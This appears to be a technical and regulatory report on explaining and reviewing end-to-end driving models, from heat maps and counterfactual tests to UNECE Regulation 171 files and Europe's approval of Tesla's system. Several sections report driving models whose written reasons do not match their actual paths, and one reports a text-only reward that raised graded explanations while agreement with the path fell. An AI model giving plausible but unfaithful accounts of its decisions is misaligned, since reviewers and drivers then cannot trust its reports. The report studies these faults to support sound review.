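A heat map colours the camera image to show which pixels influenced the output most. The simplest method uses the image and the network's weights to calculate, for each pixel, how much the braking would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. If the pedestrian is red and the car ahead is dark, this suggests, but does not prove, that the system braked for the pedestrian.

But the calculation only covers slight changes. Suppose the network gives the pedestrian a score from 0 to 1 for stepping into the road, and the car brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the score is above 0.6. At a score of 0.9, a slightly brighter pixel makes no difference to the braking. The pedestrian therefore stays dark on the map, even though the car would not have braked without the pedestrian. Heat maps also don't show which feature of a bright area the network responds to. A bright patch on the car ahead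 could mean that the network responds to the shrinking gap or only to the brake lights.

Some heat maps look convincing only because they trace the outlines of objects. A reviewer can check for this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it gives no information about what the network learned. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to the network's layers as a necessary condition for faithfulness, so a method that passes such a test may still be wrong. Heat maps take little compute, though, and one that highlights an advertising hoarding is a good reason to run a proper experiment.

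### Removing the pedestrian

The proper experiment is for the reviewer to rerun the model with the pedestrian edited out of the video, then with the car ahead edited out, and then with both edited out.

| What the model responds to | Original scene | No pedestrian | No car ahead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| The pedestrian | 3 m/s² | 0 | 3 m/s² | 0 |
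| Either of them | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 0 |
| Only the two together | 3 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else, such as the crossing | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

If the reviewer never removes both cues at once, they can't distinguish a model that brakes for either cue from one that brakes at every crossing.

If an edit removes the car ahead but leaves the red glow of its brake lights on the road, the model may still respond to the glow. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three editing tools before choosing one. The best scored 4.61 out of 5, largely because it also removed shadows and reflections, and the other two scored 3.40 and 3.65. The researchers still checked the edited frames and discarded scenes in which something showed that the removed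 object had been there.

Many models also receive the car's recent motion. If the recording starts after the car has begun to brake, the model may keep braking only because the car was already braking, which is the copycat problem. The reviewer should therefore start the recording before the braking begins.

The question is also ambiguous. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) counts an object as a cause if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different had the object been absent for the previous two seconds. Suppose the car ahead was slowing down for the pedestrian. Without the pedestrian, neither car would have braked, so the pedestrian counts as a cause even if the model ignores pedestrians. In the edited video, however, the car ahead still slows down. An accident investigator may want to know what would have happened on the road, but a reviewer deciding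 whether to trust the model with pedestrians needs the result from the edited video.

Reviewers can also add objects to a scene. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to put hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. They tested models that describe their reasons in words, and counted a success only if both the description and the planned path responded properly to the hazard. Their own model, trained to give consistent reasons, succeeded in 7.6% of scenes (about five), and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three). They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. The low scores are more informative than the difference, although none of the models had trained on generated images.

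### Looking inside the network

If the model outputs intermediate estimates, as UniAD does, a specialist might see that it detected both the pedestrian and the car ahead, and predicted that the pedestrian would stay on the kerb. The car ahead is then the likelier reason for the braking. To test whether the planner uses the prediction, the specialist can change it so that the pedestrian steps out, then rerun only the planner. If the braking stays the same, the planner either doesn't use that prediction or gets its information about the pedestrian some other way.

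A developer can also force the model to decide through named concepts. One network turns the image into a few numbers, such as the likelihood that a pedestrian will cross (c₁) and how urgent it is to slow for the car ahead (c₂), and a simple formula turns these into braking:

braking = 2c₁ + 3c₂

With c₁ at 0.15 and c₂ at 0.9, the car brakes at 0.3 + 2.7 = 3 m/s², and nine-tenths of that is due to the car ahead. This is the clearest explanation any of these methods can give, provided that the concept values measure what their labels suggest. A network trained mainly to get the braking right may have learned to raise c₁ at every crossing, with or without a pedestrian. The reviewer should therefore compare the concept values with labelled images, including images of empty crossings. The formula also can't respond to anything that doesn't affect a concept value, such as a mattress on the road.

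If the network has no named concepts, specialists can use a probe to look for concepts it has learned. They record the network's internal activity on thousands of images, then train a small classifier to tell from that activity whether a pedestrian is present. If the classifier is right on 95% of new images, the network contains information about pedestrians, unless 95% of those images show a pedestrian, since always answering yes would then score as well. The information may still have no effect on the network's driving. To find out, specialists have to alter the part of the activity that the probe uses and see whether the braking changes.

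Another approach is to approximate the model with a small decision tree that people can read. The specialist runs the model on 10,000 scenes, records when it brakes, and fits the tree to the results. The tree might brake only when the gap to the car ahead is below two seconds. If it matches the model in 98% of scenes, it disagrees with the model in the other 200, and those could be all the scenes with a pedestrian and no car ahead. This is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another, and it is especially serious here because the reviewer is asking about the rare scenes.

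### Models that give their reasons in words

Vision-language-action models seem to make all this unnecessary. They take in camera images, write a short text about what the car should do and why, and produce a path. In our scene, such a model might write "Slow down to keep distance from the car ahead".

How useful this text is depends on where it comes from. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early model in its Alpamayo line, describes a training set of 700,000 video segments with explanations. If a human driver brakes in a recording, for example, an annotator watches the two seconds before the decision and marks anything that might have influenced it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list and writes an explanation. GPT-5 labelled most of the segments in a similar way, and NVIDIA aimed to have people verify about a tenth of all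 the segments.

The model learns to reproduce both the annotator's explanation and the human driver's path, so its text is a prediction of what an annotator would write about a human driver. NVIDIA also tells annotators to prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, over a background condition, such as a red light further on. In our scene, annotators would probably write about the car ahead, and the model would learn to do the same even if its own braking depended on the pedestrian.

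NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. For one reward, another AI model graded the text against the reference explanation. A second reward went to outputs whose described manoeuvre matched the path, and a third to safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's. When NVIDIA rewarded only the text, the text's grades rose, but it matched the path less often than before. With the full training, agreement between text and path improved by 37%.

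Even perfect agreement would not prove that the text influenced the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the part of Alpamayo that produces the path receives information from the images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. That part could work out the path from the images alone while the rest of the model wrote a matching explanation. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning and found that the path often improved when the text stayed the same or got worse.

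### Does changing the text change the path?

Researchers can test the influence of the text by changing it while keeping the images the same. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied this idea to language models, cutting their written reasoning short or corrupting it to see whether their answers changed.

Manalu and colleagues applied it to four driving models. They deleted the text, or rewrote it to describe a different manoeuvre, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left". Because a model might react to any change in wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked out the cameras. The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres.

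| Model | Text deleted | Manoeuvre rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION's path depended slightly on having some text but not on whether the text described the right manoeuvre, so a reviewer can't rely on that text to explain its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its text. Rewriting the text moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres, which would be more than half a lane if the movement was sideways. Manalu and colleagues consider this response weak because it was only a fifth of the response to blank cameras, but losing every camera is an extreme comparison.

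Other evidence is mixed. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which also found that the text influences Alpamayo 1.5's driving but not ORION's. Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with contradictory instructions and saw no change in its path, but they tested only one scene.

Perhaps the path should not always follow the text. If somebody changes the text to "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, a safe model should brake anyway. A model that ignores false text may drive better, but its text is then a poor explanation of what it does.

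Agreement between text and path can also mislead readers about how much the text influences the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes, although rewriting the text had little effect on the path. Alpamayo 1.5 was the most sensitive to rewriting, yet its path matched the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance.

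That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on, so a bend could hide a small manoeuvre. At 10 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car following its lane ends up 4.1 metres to one side after 6.4 seconds, which would hide a half-metre move the other way. Yu and colleagues took the shape of the lane into account when they checked 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They rejected 50 of the texts as unreliable, mostly because the scene did not support them, for example when the "lead vehicle" was in another lane. The texts were much more reliable for keeping in lane (61 of 75) than for changing lanes (16 of 42). Of the 100 remaining texts, 26 did not match the path.

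Manalu and colleagues also removed the object that a model had given as its reason and had the model write a new text. Encouragingly, the new text never described the object as still present, but the new path did not always match the new text. They do not report how often the two failed to match.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a more favourable result from 15,968 tests in which researchers disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason changed, and by 4.1 metres when it did not. But a severe disturbance could change both the stated reason and the path without either affecting the other. Also, 4.1 metres is more than a lane's width, so the driving can change even when the stated reason does not.

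### A test of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which depends only on whether people find the explanation convincing. An explanation can be unfaithful either by leaving out a factor that mattered or by including one that did not. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes separate measures for each of these failures.

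A reviewer can test any of the explanations above by using them to make predictions:

1. Choose the scenes and decide what counts as a change, such as braking that falls by more than 1 m/s².
2. Use the explanation to predict what will happen when one object disappears.
3. Remove the object and rerun the scene.
4. Count the correct predictions, and compare them with those of a simple rule that ignores the explanation.

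Some models, including Alpamayo, start each path from random numbers, so the reviewer should use the same random numbers for both runs and then repeat the comparison with a different set.

In an example with invented counts, the reviewer uses 40 scenes with a pedestrian and a car ahead, and removes one object from each.

| Explanation | Object removed | Predicted braking | Scenes | Correct predictions |
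|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Car ahead | Falls | 14 | 13 |
| Car ahead | Pedestrian | Stays the same | 14 | 12 |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Falls | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | Car ahead | Stays the same | 6 | 5 |

The explanations predicted 32 of the 40 results correctly, or 80%. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain this is. For a proportion p in n scenes, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

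where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 0.8 and n at 40, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 90%. With 320 correct predictions in 400 scenes, the range would shrink to between 76% and 84%.

The explanation looks less useful when compared with a simple rule. Someone who always assumed that the car ahead caused the braking would have been right in 30 of the 40 scenes. The explanation and the rule led to different predictions in only 12 scenes, and the explanation was right in seven of these, which could easily be luck.

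The overall score also hides the most important result, which is that removing the pedestrian reduced the braking in only two of the six scenes where the explanation gave the pedestrian as the reason. With so few scenes, the interval runs from 10% to 70%, so this doesn't prove that pedestrians have no effect on the model's braking. But the reviewer should test many more scenes with a pedestrian and no car ahead.

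The rerun shows what caused the braking, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on opinions, which can be unreliable. Chembu and colleagues used an AI model to identify the causes in 3,189 driving samples, and people then had to correct 46% of its results. The most common error was labeling something irrelevant as a cause.

If an explanation gives numbers, the reviewer can measure how far off they are. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) calls this infidelity, the average of

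(predicted change − observed change)²

Suppose a heat map attributes 2 m/s² of the braking to the pedestrian and 1 m/s² to the car ahead. Removing the pedestrian reduces the braking by 0.2 m/s², and removing the car reduces it by 2.6 m/s². The squared errors are 1.8² = 3.24 and 1.6² = 2.56, and their average, the infidelity, is 2.9. A perfect explanation would score zero. The result depends on which changes the reviewer tries. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) covers this measure alongside other criteria that can contradict it. The maker should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

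### Do explanations help specialists find faults?

Even a faithful explanation helps a review only if specialists notice the fault it reveals. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions for ten photos to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each photo had influenced the model, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

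That is a large effect, but the conditions were ideal because the model had one glaring fault that the explanations clearly revealed. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photos a second time without explanations.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, was less encouraging. They asked 54 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which were defective. The participants saw heat maps alongside the predictions, but relied mainly on whether the predictions were right. This is a problem for driving, because reviewers most need help with models whose predictions look right, such as one that brakes correctly for the wrong reason.

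Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a more practical use for explanations is to help specialists choose which paths to check. Among the 100 outputs with reliable text, seven of the 26 paths that did not match the text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. A specialist who checked only the mismatches would have found seven of the nine unsafe paths by examining about a quarter of the total. However, people first had to reject the 50 unreliable texts by hand. Yu and colleagues' software for finding mismatches automatically caught most of the unsafe ones but raised many false alarms.

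Studies of passengers' trust cannot replace this kind of evidence. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can make the public more willing to accept automated cars, but a false explanation may reassure a passenger as much as a true one.

### From a suspicion to a safety argument

Methods such as heat maps are most useful for finding faults and choosing new tests. If a heat map highlights the brake lights of the car ahead, the reviewer can test the model on video edited to show a trailer with broken lights. If the model then fails to brake, the reviewer has found a fault, whether or not the heat map correctly showed what the model relied on. Repeating the test in a realistic simulation or on a test track can confirm that the video editing did not cause the failure.

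A clean result is much weaker evidence, because no number of successful reruns can show that the model has no dangerous dependence left. If the reviewer lists 20 things that may be present in a scene, such as a pedestrian, rain or a crossing, there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. A model may brake for pedestrians in the rain and for pedestrians at night, but not for pedestrians on a rainy night, and a reviewer who changes one thing at a time will miss that. The list may also leave out a cue the reviewer didn't suspect, like the word "portable" in Rudin's X-ray example.

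A maker that has used these methods thoroughly can reasonably claim to have looked for particular false cues and removed the ones it found. It still needs other safeguards, such as a safety envelope with its own way of detecting pedestrians, against the cues that nobody looked for.

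## Documenting and reviewing rules and parameters

An approval authority can't test every situation in which a car may brake or change lane, so it relies on the manufacturer's documents for the rest. Annex 3 of Regulation 171 specifies what those documents must contain and how the authority checks them against the car. The clause numbers below come from the original 2024 text.

### The review file

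UNECE wants the documentation to be brief but to explain the whole system. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part of the file | What the maker must provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functions (3.2) | A simple explanation of every function and control strategy | The car changes lane when the driver indicates and the gap behind is large enough |
| Inputs (3.2.1) | Every input, its working range and how it affects behaviour | Rear radar, 0 to 90 metres: a short gap blocks the lane change |
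| Outputs (3.2.2) | Every variable the system controls, its limits, and whether control is direct or through another system | Steering torque, at most 5 N·m, through the power-steering computer |
| Layout (3.3) | The components, their connections and the priority of signals | The driver's steering torque goes first on a shared data line |
| Safety concept (3.4) | How the system stays safe with and without a fault | If the rear radar fails, lane changes stop but lane keeping continues |

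The maker must also declare any function that is installed but disabled, and the authority must review it before drivers can use it. Otherwise, a maker could install an unreviewed function at the factory and switch it on later.

The authority then assesses whether the safety concept is "understandable, logical" and whether the maker has completed a suitable validation plan. A logical explanation can still rest on a false assumption, so the authority also tests selected functions and simulates a fault in at least one component. UNECE rules out tests with several simultaneous faults, so a reviewer concerned about a camera and a torque sensor failing together has to check the maker's analysis.

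Annex 3 also requires tests in which "a declared function is overridden". Here "overridden" means that another electronic function takes over, not the driver, as when emergency braking takes over from cruise control. The file also needs tests of the driver's override, which the maker has to demonstrate separately under the clauses on the brake, accelerator and steering.

The maker gives the authority the descriptions but may keep its detailed analysis of hazards and faults, as long as the authority can inspect it, for example at the maker's engineering site. Keeping the analysis protects trade secrets, but visiting inspectors will see only what they know to ask for. They should agree on a list of questions beforehand and record the version of every document they read, so that someone can later check what the approval was based on. Both the descriptions and the analysis must remain available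 for ten years after production ends.

### What an input list can mean for a camera

The maker can easily state how each variable in a written rule affects behaviour. For example, the entry for the gap could be "The system brakes when the gap falls below two seconds."

An end-to-end model has no such entry. If eight cameras each supply two million pixels, the model receives 16 million inputs at every moment, and a pixel that shows a lorry now may show the sky a second later. The maker could instead list each camera as one input whose images affect steering and speed, which would be accurate but of no use to the reviewer.

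A more useful entry describes things in the scene, such as a gap or a closing speed, even though the model never receives them as numbers. The maker varies them in simulation or on a track and records what the car does. The results below are invented and describe a car approaching slower traffic at 30 metres per second.

| Closing speed | Typical gap when braking begins | Range in 95% of runs | Runs without braking |
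|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 62 m | 55–70 m | 0 of 1,000 |
| 15 m/s | 118 m | 96–137 m | 0 of 1,000 |
| 30 m/s (stationary car) | 160 m | 88–190 m | 4 of 1,000 |

A reviewer would look first at the last row, where the wide range suggests that something other than the gap affects the braking, and the four failures need an explanation. The table doesn't show which cues the model responds to, so the maker should add results from tests that remove individual cues, for example by using a car whose brake lights don't work.

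UNECE asks how a variable affects behaviour, not how the software calculates the response, so measurements like these arguably satisfy the wording. But they hold only for the combinations of values that the maker tested. Five variables with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and the maker has to state in the file which ones it tested.

The driver's steering torque, the set speed and the limits of a safety envelope can all act outside the model, so the maker can document their effects as exactly as those of a written rule. A reviewer can reasonably accept measured responses for how smoothly the car drives, but should insist on an exact limit wherever a wrong response could injure someone.

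### One rule documented in full

UNECE's rule for changing lanes in front of an approaching vehicle (6.2.4.1) shows how much a complete entry has to contain. The system must leave enough room for the approaching driver to slow down at no more than 3 m/s², after a short delay, without coming closer than the distance the car covers in one second. With speeds in metres per second, the smallest permitted gap is

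d = v + A·(u − v) + (u − v)²/(2·3)

where v is the car's speed, u is the approaching vehicle's speed and A is the delay. The delay is 0.4 seconds if the car has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving sideways towards the lane marking. Otherwise it is 1.4 seconds. The reason is presumably that an approaching driver who has watched the car drift over for a second is already prepared to brake.

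For a car at 90 km/h and another approaching at 130 km/h, v is 25 m/s, u is 36.1 m/s and the difference is 11.1 m/s. The one-second gap takes 25 metres and the braking takes 20.6 metres. The short delay adds 4.4 metres, for a total of 50 metres, and the long delay adds 15.6 metres, for a total of 61 metres.

| Field | Entry (owner, test, version and radar range are invented) |
|---|---|
| Condition | The gap is at least d when the front tyre reaches the lane marking |
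| Action | Cross the marking; if the gap is too short, stay in lane and inform the driver |
| Reason | The approaching driver never has to brake harder than 3 m/s² |
| Parameters | Braking 3 m/s²; final gap 1 s; delay 0.4 or 1.4 s; rear detection range 90 m |
| Source | Regulation 171, clause 6.2.4.1, original text; detection range from the maker's radar tests |
| Owner | The lead engineer for lane changes, who must approve any change |
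| Test | A car approaches at 130 km/h with gaps of 45, 55 and 65 metres, detected for either half a second or a full second |
| Version | Rule 3.2, in software release 2026.4 |

The test at a 55-metre gap is the most informative, because a system that always used the short delay would pass at 45 and 65 metres and fail only at 55. At this gap, the car should change lane if it has detected the other vehicle for a full second, but stay in its lane if it has detected it for only half a second.

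The detection range belongs in the entry because it affects the lowest speed at which the car may change lane. When the system detects no approaching vehicle, UNECE requires it to assume that one is just beyond the radar's range, travelling at the speed limit or at 130 km/h, whichever is lower, and to use the short delay. (For lane changes that the system proposes, it must add 10% to the speed limit, still with a ceiling of 130 km/h.) A slower car therefore needs a longer detection range behind it. At 60 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the system needs a range of 87 metres. If dirt on the radar cuts its range from 90 to 70 metres, the car may no longer change lane below about 72 km/h, and the software must account for this.

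Writing the rule out also shows that the speed it assumes for approaching cars can be too low. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car may approach from behind at 180 km/h. If the assisted car is travelling at 90 km/h, a radar range of 50 metres would satisfy the rule's calculation, but the faster approaching car would require 139 metres. A driver 51 metres behind would have to brake at 7.6 m/s² just to avoid hitting the assisted car. UNECE also has a general rule against forcing other drivers to brake harder than they can manage, so a maker that sells cars in Germany should document a higher assumed speed.

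The version field matters because the rule may change. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let makers depart from this calculation at speeds up to 60 km/h if they explain their method to the authority. Some flexibility is sensible, because drivers in slow, dense traffic rarely leave gaps as long as the formula requires. But the low-speed rule would then come from the maker's reasoning, and a reviewer could no longer check it by looking up a clause.

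### What the safety standards add

Carmakers also use four standards to decide what to include in the file. Annex 3 names none of them, but like the first two, it distinguishes risks caused by faults from risks that arise without a fault.

| Standard | What it deals with | Example for the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Failures of electronics and software | The radar freezes and keeps reporting an empty lane |
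| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as designed but are not good enough, and foreseeable misuse | The radar works but can't separate a motorcycle from the lorry beside it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Weaknesses in AI components, including their training data | The training data include few motorcycles at night |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Whether the whole argument for safety holds, before and after release | The maker assumed 130 km/h, but traffic often arrives faster |

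ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The grade, from A to D, determines how rigorous the development must be, with D the strictest. For a steering fault that could kill someone in everyday traffic, the grade is D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, C if at least 90% could, and B if at least 99% could. A maker can therefore save a good deal of work by assuming capable drivers. To support the 90% figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, it would need to test 29 drivers and have all of them avoid the harm. The reviewer should ask which tests support the grade.

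ISO 21448 better covers the failures in Volvo's track experiments, because no component broke when the car did not respond to a stationary object. Makers following it search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the number they don't know about. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to selecting and labelling data, training a model and monitoring it afterwards. It is a provisional specification, not yet a full standard.

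UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. A driver-assistance maker can still borrow its central requirement, a safety case, which is a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. For the lane change, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula leaves enough room | The calculation above | Traffic faster than the maker assumed |
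| The car measures gaps and speeds accurately enough | Recordings compared with a reference sensor | Few motorcycles or wet nights in the recordings |
| The limit holds whatever the planner proposes | Tests with forbidden lane changes | A second route by which the planner can command the steering |
| Updates don't change the limit unnoticed | A comparison of parameters at every release | A parameter stored outside the files compared |

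Linking the claims in the radar file to those in the planner file can change the rule. Suppose the radar may overestimate the gap by 3 metres and underestimate the other car's speed by 1 m/s. The higher speed raises the required gap from 50 to 54 metres, and the distance error adds another 3, so the software has to require a measured gap of 57 metres to ensure that the actual gap is large enough. If separate teams write the two files, each file can be correct and the car can still cut in too closely.

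### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, control of training data, documentation, logging and human oversight. Article 2(2) exempts products under the EU's vehicle type-approval laws, including systems that steer a car, from nearly all of these duties. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules for AI safety components.

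Regulation 171 belongs to that separate body of law. A draft in the Council of the European Union's register revises the annexes of the EU's vehicle safety regulation to take account of it. A reviewer therefore can't reject a planner for breaching the AI Act's rules on training data unless vehicle law adopts them. The reviewer can still ask about the data under Annex 3, which requires the maker to identify its software design methods and show how it arrived at the system's logic. For a trained model, an answer that left out the training data would be incomplete.

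### Passing a test twice

UNECE requires at least two runs of each basic track test. If one run fails, the authority repeats the test once, and the system passes with two successes. If the chance of success in each run is q and the runs are independent, the chance of passing is

q² + 2q²(1 − q) = q²(3 − 2q)

| Success rate in each run | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% |
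| 70% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% |

A system that hits the obstacle in 30% of runs would therefore pass more than 75% of the time. UNECE also requires documentary evidence, supplied by the maker, that the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority may demand more runs. If it required 18 successes in 20 runs, only 4% of systems with a 70% success rate would pass, but about a third of systems that just meet the 90% standard would fail.

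Every system varies a little from run to run because the light and the condition of the tyres change. A learned model may vary more, since a slight change in an image can lead to a different path, and some models start each path from random numbers. A maker could make its car repeatable on the test track by using the same random numbers in every run, but the authority would then test only one set of numbers, while customers' cars would use many others. UNECE requires makers to document any modification for a test and to ensure that it doesn't affect the result, so using the same numbers in every run should disqualify the test.

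According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft supplement that goes to a vote in November 2026 is meant to clarify the repeatability of such "non-rule-based" algorithms. If the usual six-month objection period applies, the supplement could not become binding before about May 2027, even after a unanimous vote, so approvals until then are based on the two-run rule.

### The approval of Tesla's system

European authorities have already approved a driver-assistance system built on an end-to-end model, the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. It is a Level 2 system that Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. When Tesla released version 12 of Full Self-Driving in the United States, it described the software for city streets as a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code.

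The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 after 18 months of testing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* explains that RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which exempts new technologies that don't comply with existing rules if the maker shows at least an equivalent level of safety. The approval therefore doesn't settle how an end-to-end model could satisfy Regulation 171 without an exemption.

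Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch decision. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee discussed the request in June and October without voting, and its draft agenda for 15 December 2026 includes a possible vote. If the EU refuses, the Dutch approval and the national approvals that depend on it will lapse after six months.

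Little of the technical case is public. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* reports that RDW presented its reasons to the committee behind closed doors in May. In emails obtained by Reuters, a Swedish investigator expressed surprise that the system could exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. A Danish official was impressed by how the system handled rush hour in Copenhagen. The Swedish and Finnish comments concern limits and working ranges, which an Annex 3 file should state.

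The evidence Tesla did publish covers results, not decision rules. Its European study compared ordinary owners' cars with cars that Tesla's own engineers drove using the system. According to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, seven traffic-safety researchers objected that the engineers had driven far too few miles to compare crash rates. Tesla instead compared measures such as horn use, indicator use and hard braking, some of which the researchers considered poor signs of danger. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the professional drivers supervising it.

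Tesla's American figures have a different flaw. Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens* reports that, for its claim of being several times safer, Tesla counted crashes involving its own system only if an airbag deployed, but counted every crash of other cars that needed a tow truck.

The Dutch experience is more relevant but still limited. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system "without any relevant incidents". At the average American death rate, a fleet would have an 85% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the absence of deaths proves little. At the American rate for reported crashes, however, one would expect about 28 crashes. The Dutch figure could be good evidence about ordinary crashes, but only if RDW explains which incidents it counts as "relevant".

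RDW's independence also came into question. Tesla disputed RDW's €365,000 bill for five months of work, and RDW offered to reduce the depth of the review, according to The News International. RDW says it assesses all makers objectively and independently. The offer doesn't prove that the review became less thorough, but an authority paid by the company it inspects should publish what it inspected.

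Governments did obtain one concrete change. Drivers could originally set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but Tesla lowered the maximum to 10% after German objections. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the highest setting fell from 150 to 110 km/h. Officials could dispute this number and get it changed without understanding the neural network, because it was an explicit parameter.

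### Comparing one version with the next

An approval covers particular software, so everyone involved must know which version a car is running. UNECE requires a software identification number for the parts that matter to the approval. If an update changes a component's function in a way that matters under the regulation, the maker must also change that component's identification. The authority then decides whether to extend the approval, require more tests or require a new approval. TechCentral.ie reports that in Europe an authority tests each update to Tesla's system before release and can refuse it.

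An engineer can read a written rule to see whether an update alters the function. Retraining, however, may change every weight in a model without changing any of its documentation. The maker should therefore treat a retrained model as a changed function until tests show otherwise. The maker can also identify the model exactly by recording a checksum of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, but an engineer can't tell from the checksum how the model drives.

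To find out which failures an update fixed and which it introduced, the maker has to run both versions on the same scenes. Suppose the old version fails in 40 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 35. The new version may have fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 others. If eight of those 10 involve motorcycles at night, the update has made the car more dangerous for motorcyclists, even though total failures fell. The reviewer therefore needs the list of new failures as well as the totals.

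The same comparison should cover ordinary driving, including the distance the car keeps, how hard it brakes and how often it changes lanes. Drivers learn how the car usually behaves and rely on this to judge whether it is about to make a mistake.

### Records that can reconstruct a decision

After a crash, an investigator needs more than the car's speed and braking, which the event data recorder in new European cars stores for the last few seconds. To reconstruct a decision, the car must also store:

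- the software version and the checksum of the model
- the sensor data, and the list of detected objects if the system produces one
- the path that the planner proposed
- any limit that blocked or changed the path
- the command that reached the steering and brakes
- the driver's steering torque, pedal positions and direction of gaze
- any random numbers that the model used.

All of these need timestamps from the same clock. If the camera's clock is half a second ahead of the brake's, the car may seem to have braked before it detected the pedestrian.

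The sensor data take up the most space. Eight cameras that each produce 5 megabits of compressed video a second generate 150 megabytes in 30 seconds, which is easy to store for rare events but not for every journey. Compression also changes the images slightly, so the maker should check that its model makes the same decision from the stored video as it did from the original.

UNECE's original text has no detailed requirement of this kind for driver assistance. UNECE's document list for December 2025 includes a proposal for a data storage system. The new global rules for fully automated driving require cars to store safety-relevant data, but they don't cover assisted systems, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. This difference is hard to justify, since a driver who may face prosecution needs such a record at least as much as a company does.

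### Incident reports and overrides

UNECE requires manufacturers to notify the authority of any crash that deploys an airbag or injures someone seriously enough to need medical assistance, if the driver-assistance system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. A crash six seconds after the driver switches the system off therefore need not be reported. Overriding the system leaves it on, so a crash after a late override must be reported.

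The maker must then investigate whether the system was a likely cause and tell the authority about any remedy. Authorities can share this information through a common database, under guidance that GlobalAutoRegs records as adopted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers also be required to show at least every three years that their safety management still complies.

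Once a year, the maker must also report the distance driven, the number of stops for unresponsive drivers and how often the system switched itself off, but not driver overrides. UNECE lets the authority and the maker agree on additional information. Overrides should be the first addition, because when a driver steers back just in time to prevent a crash, there is no crash report.

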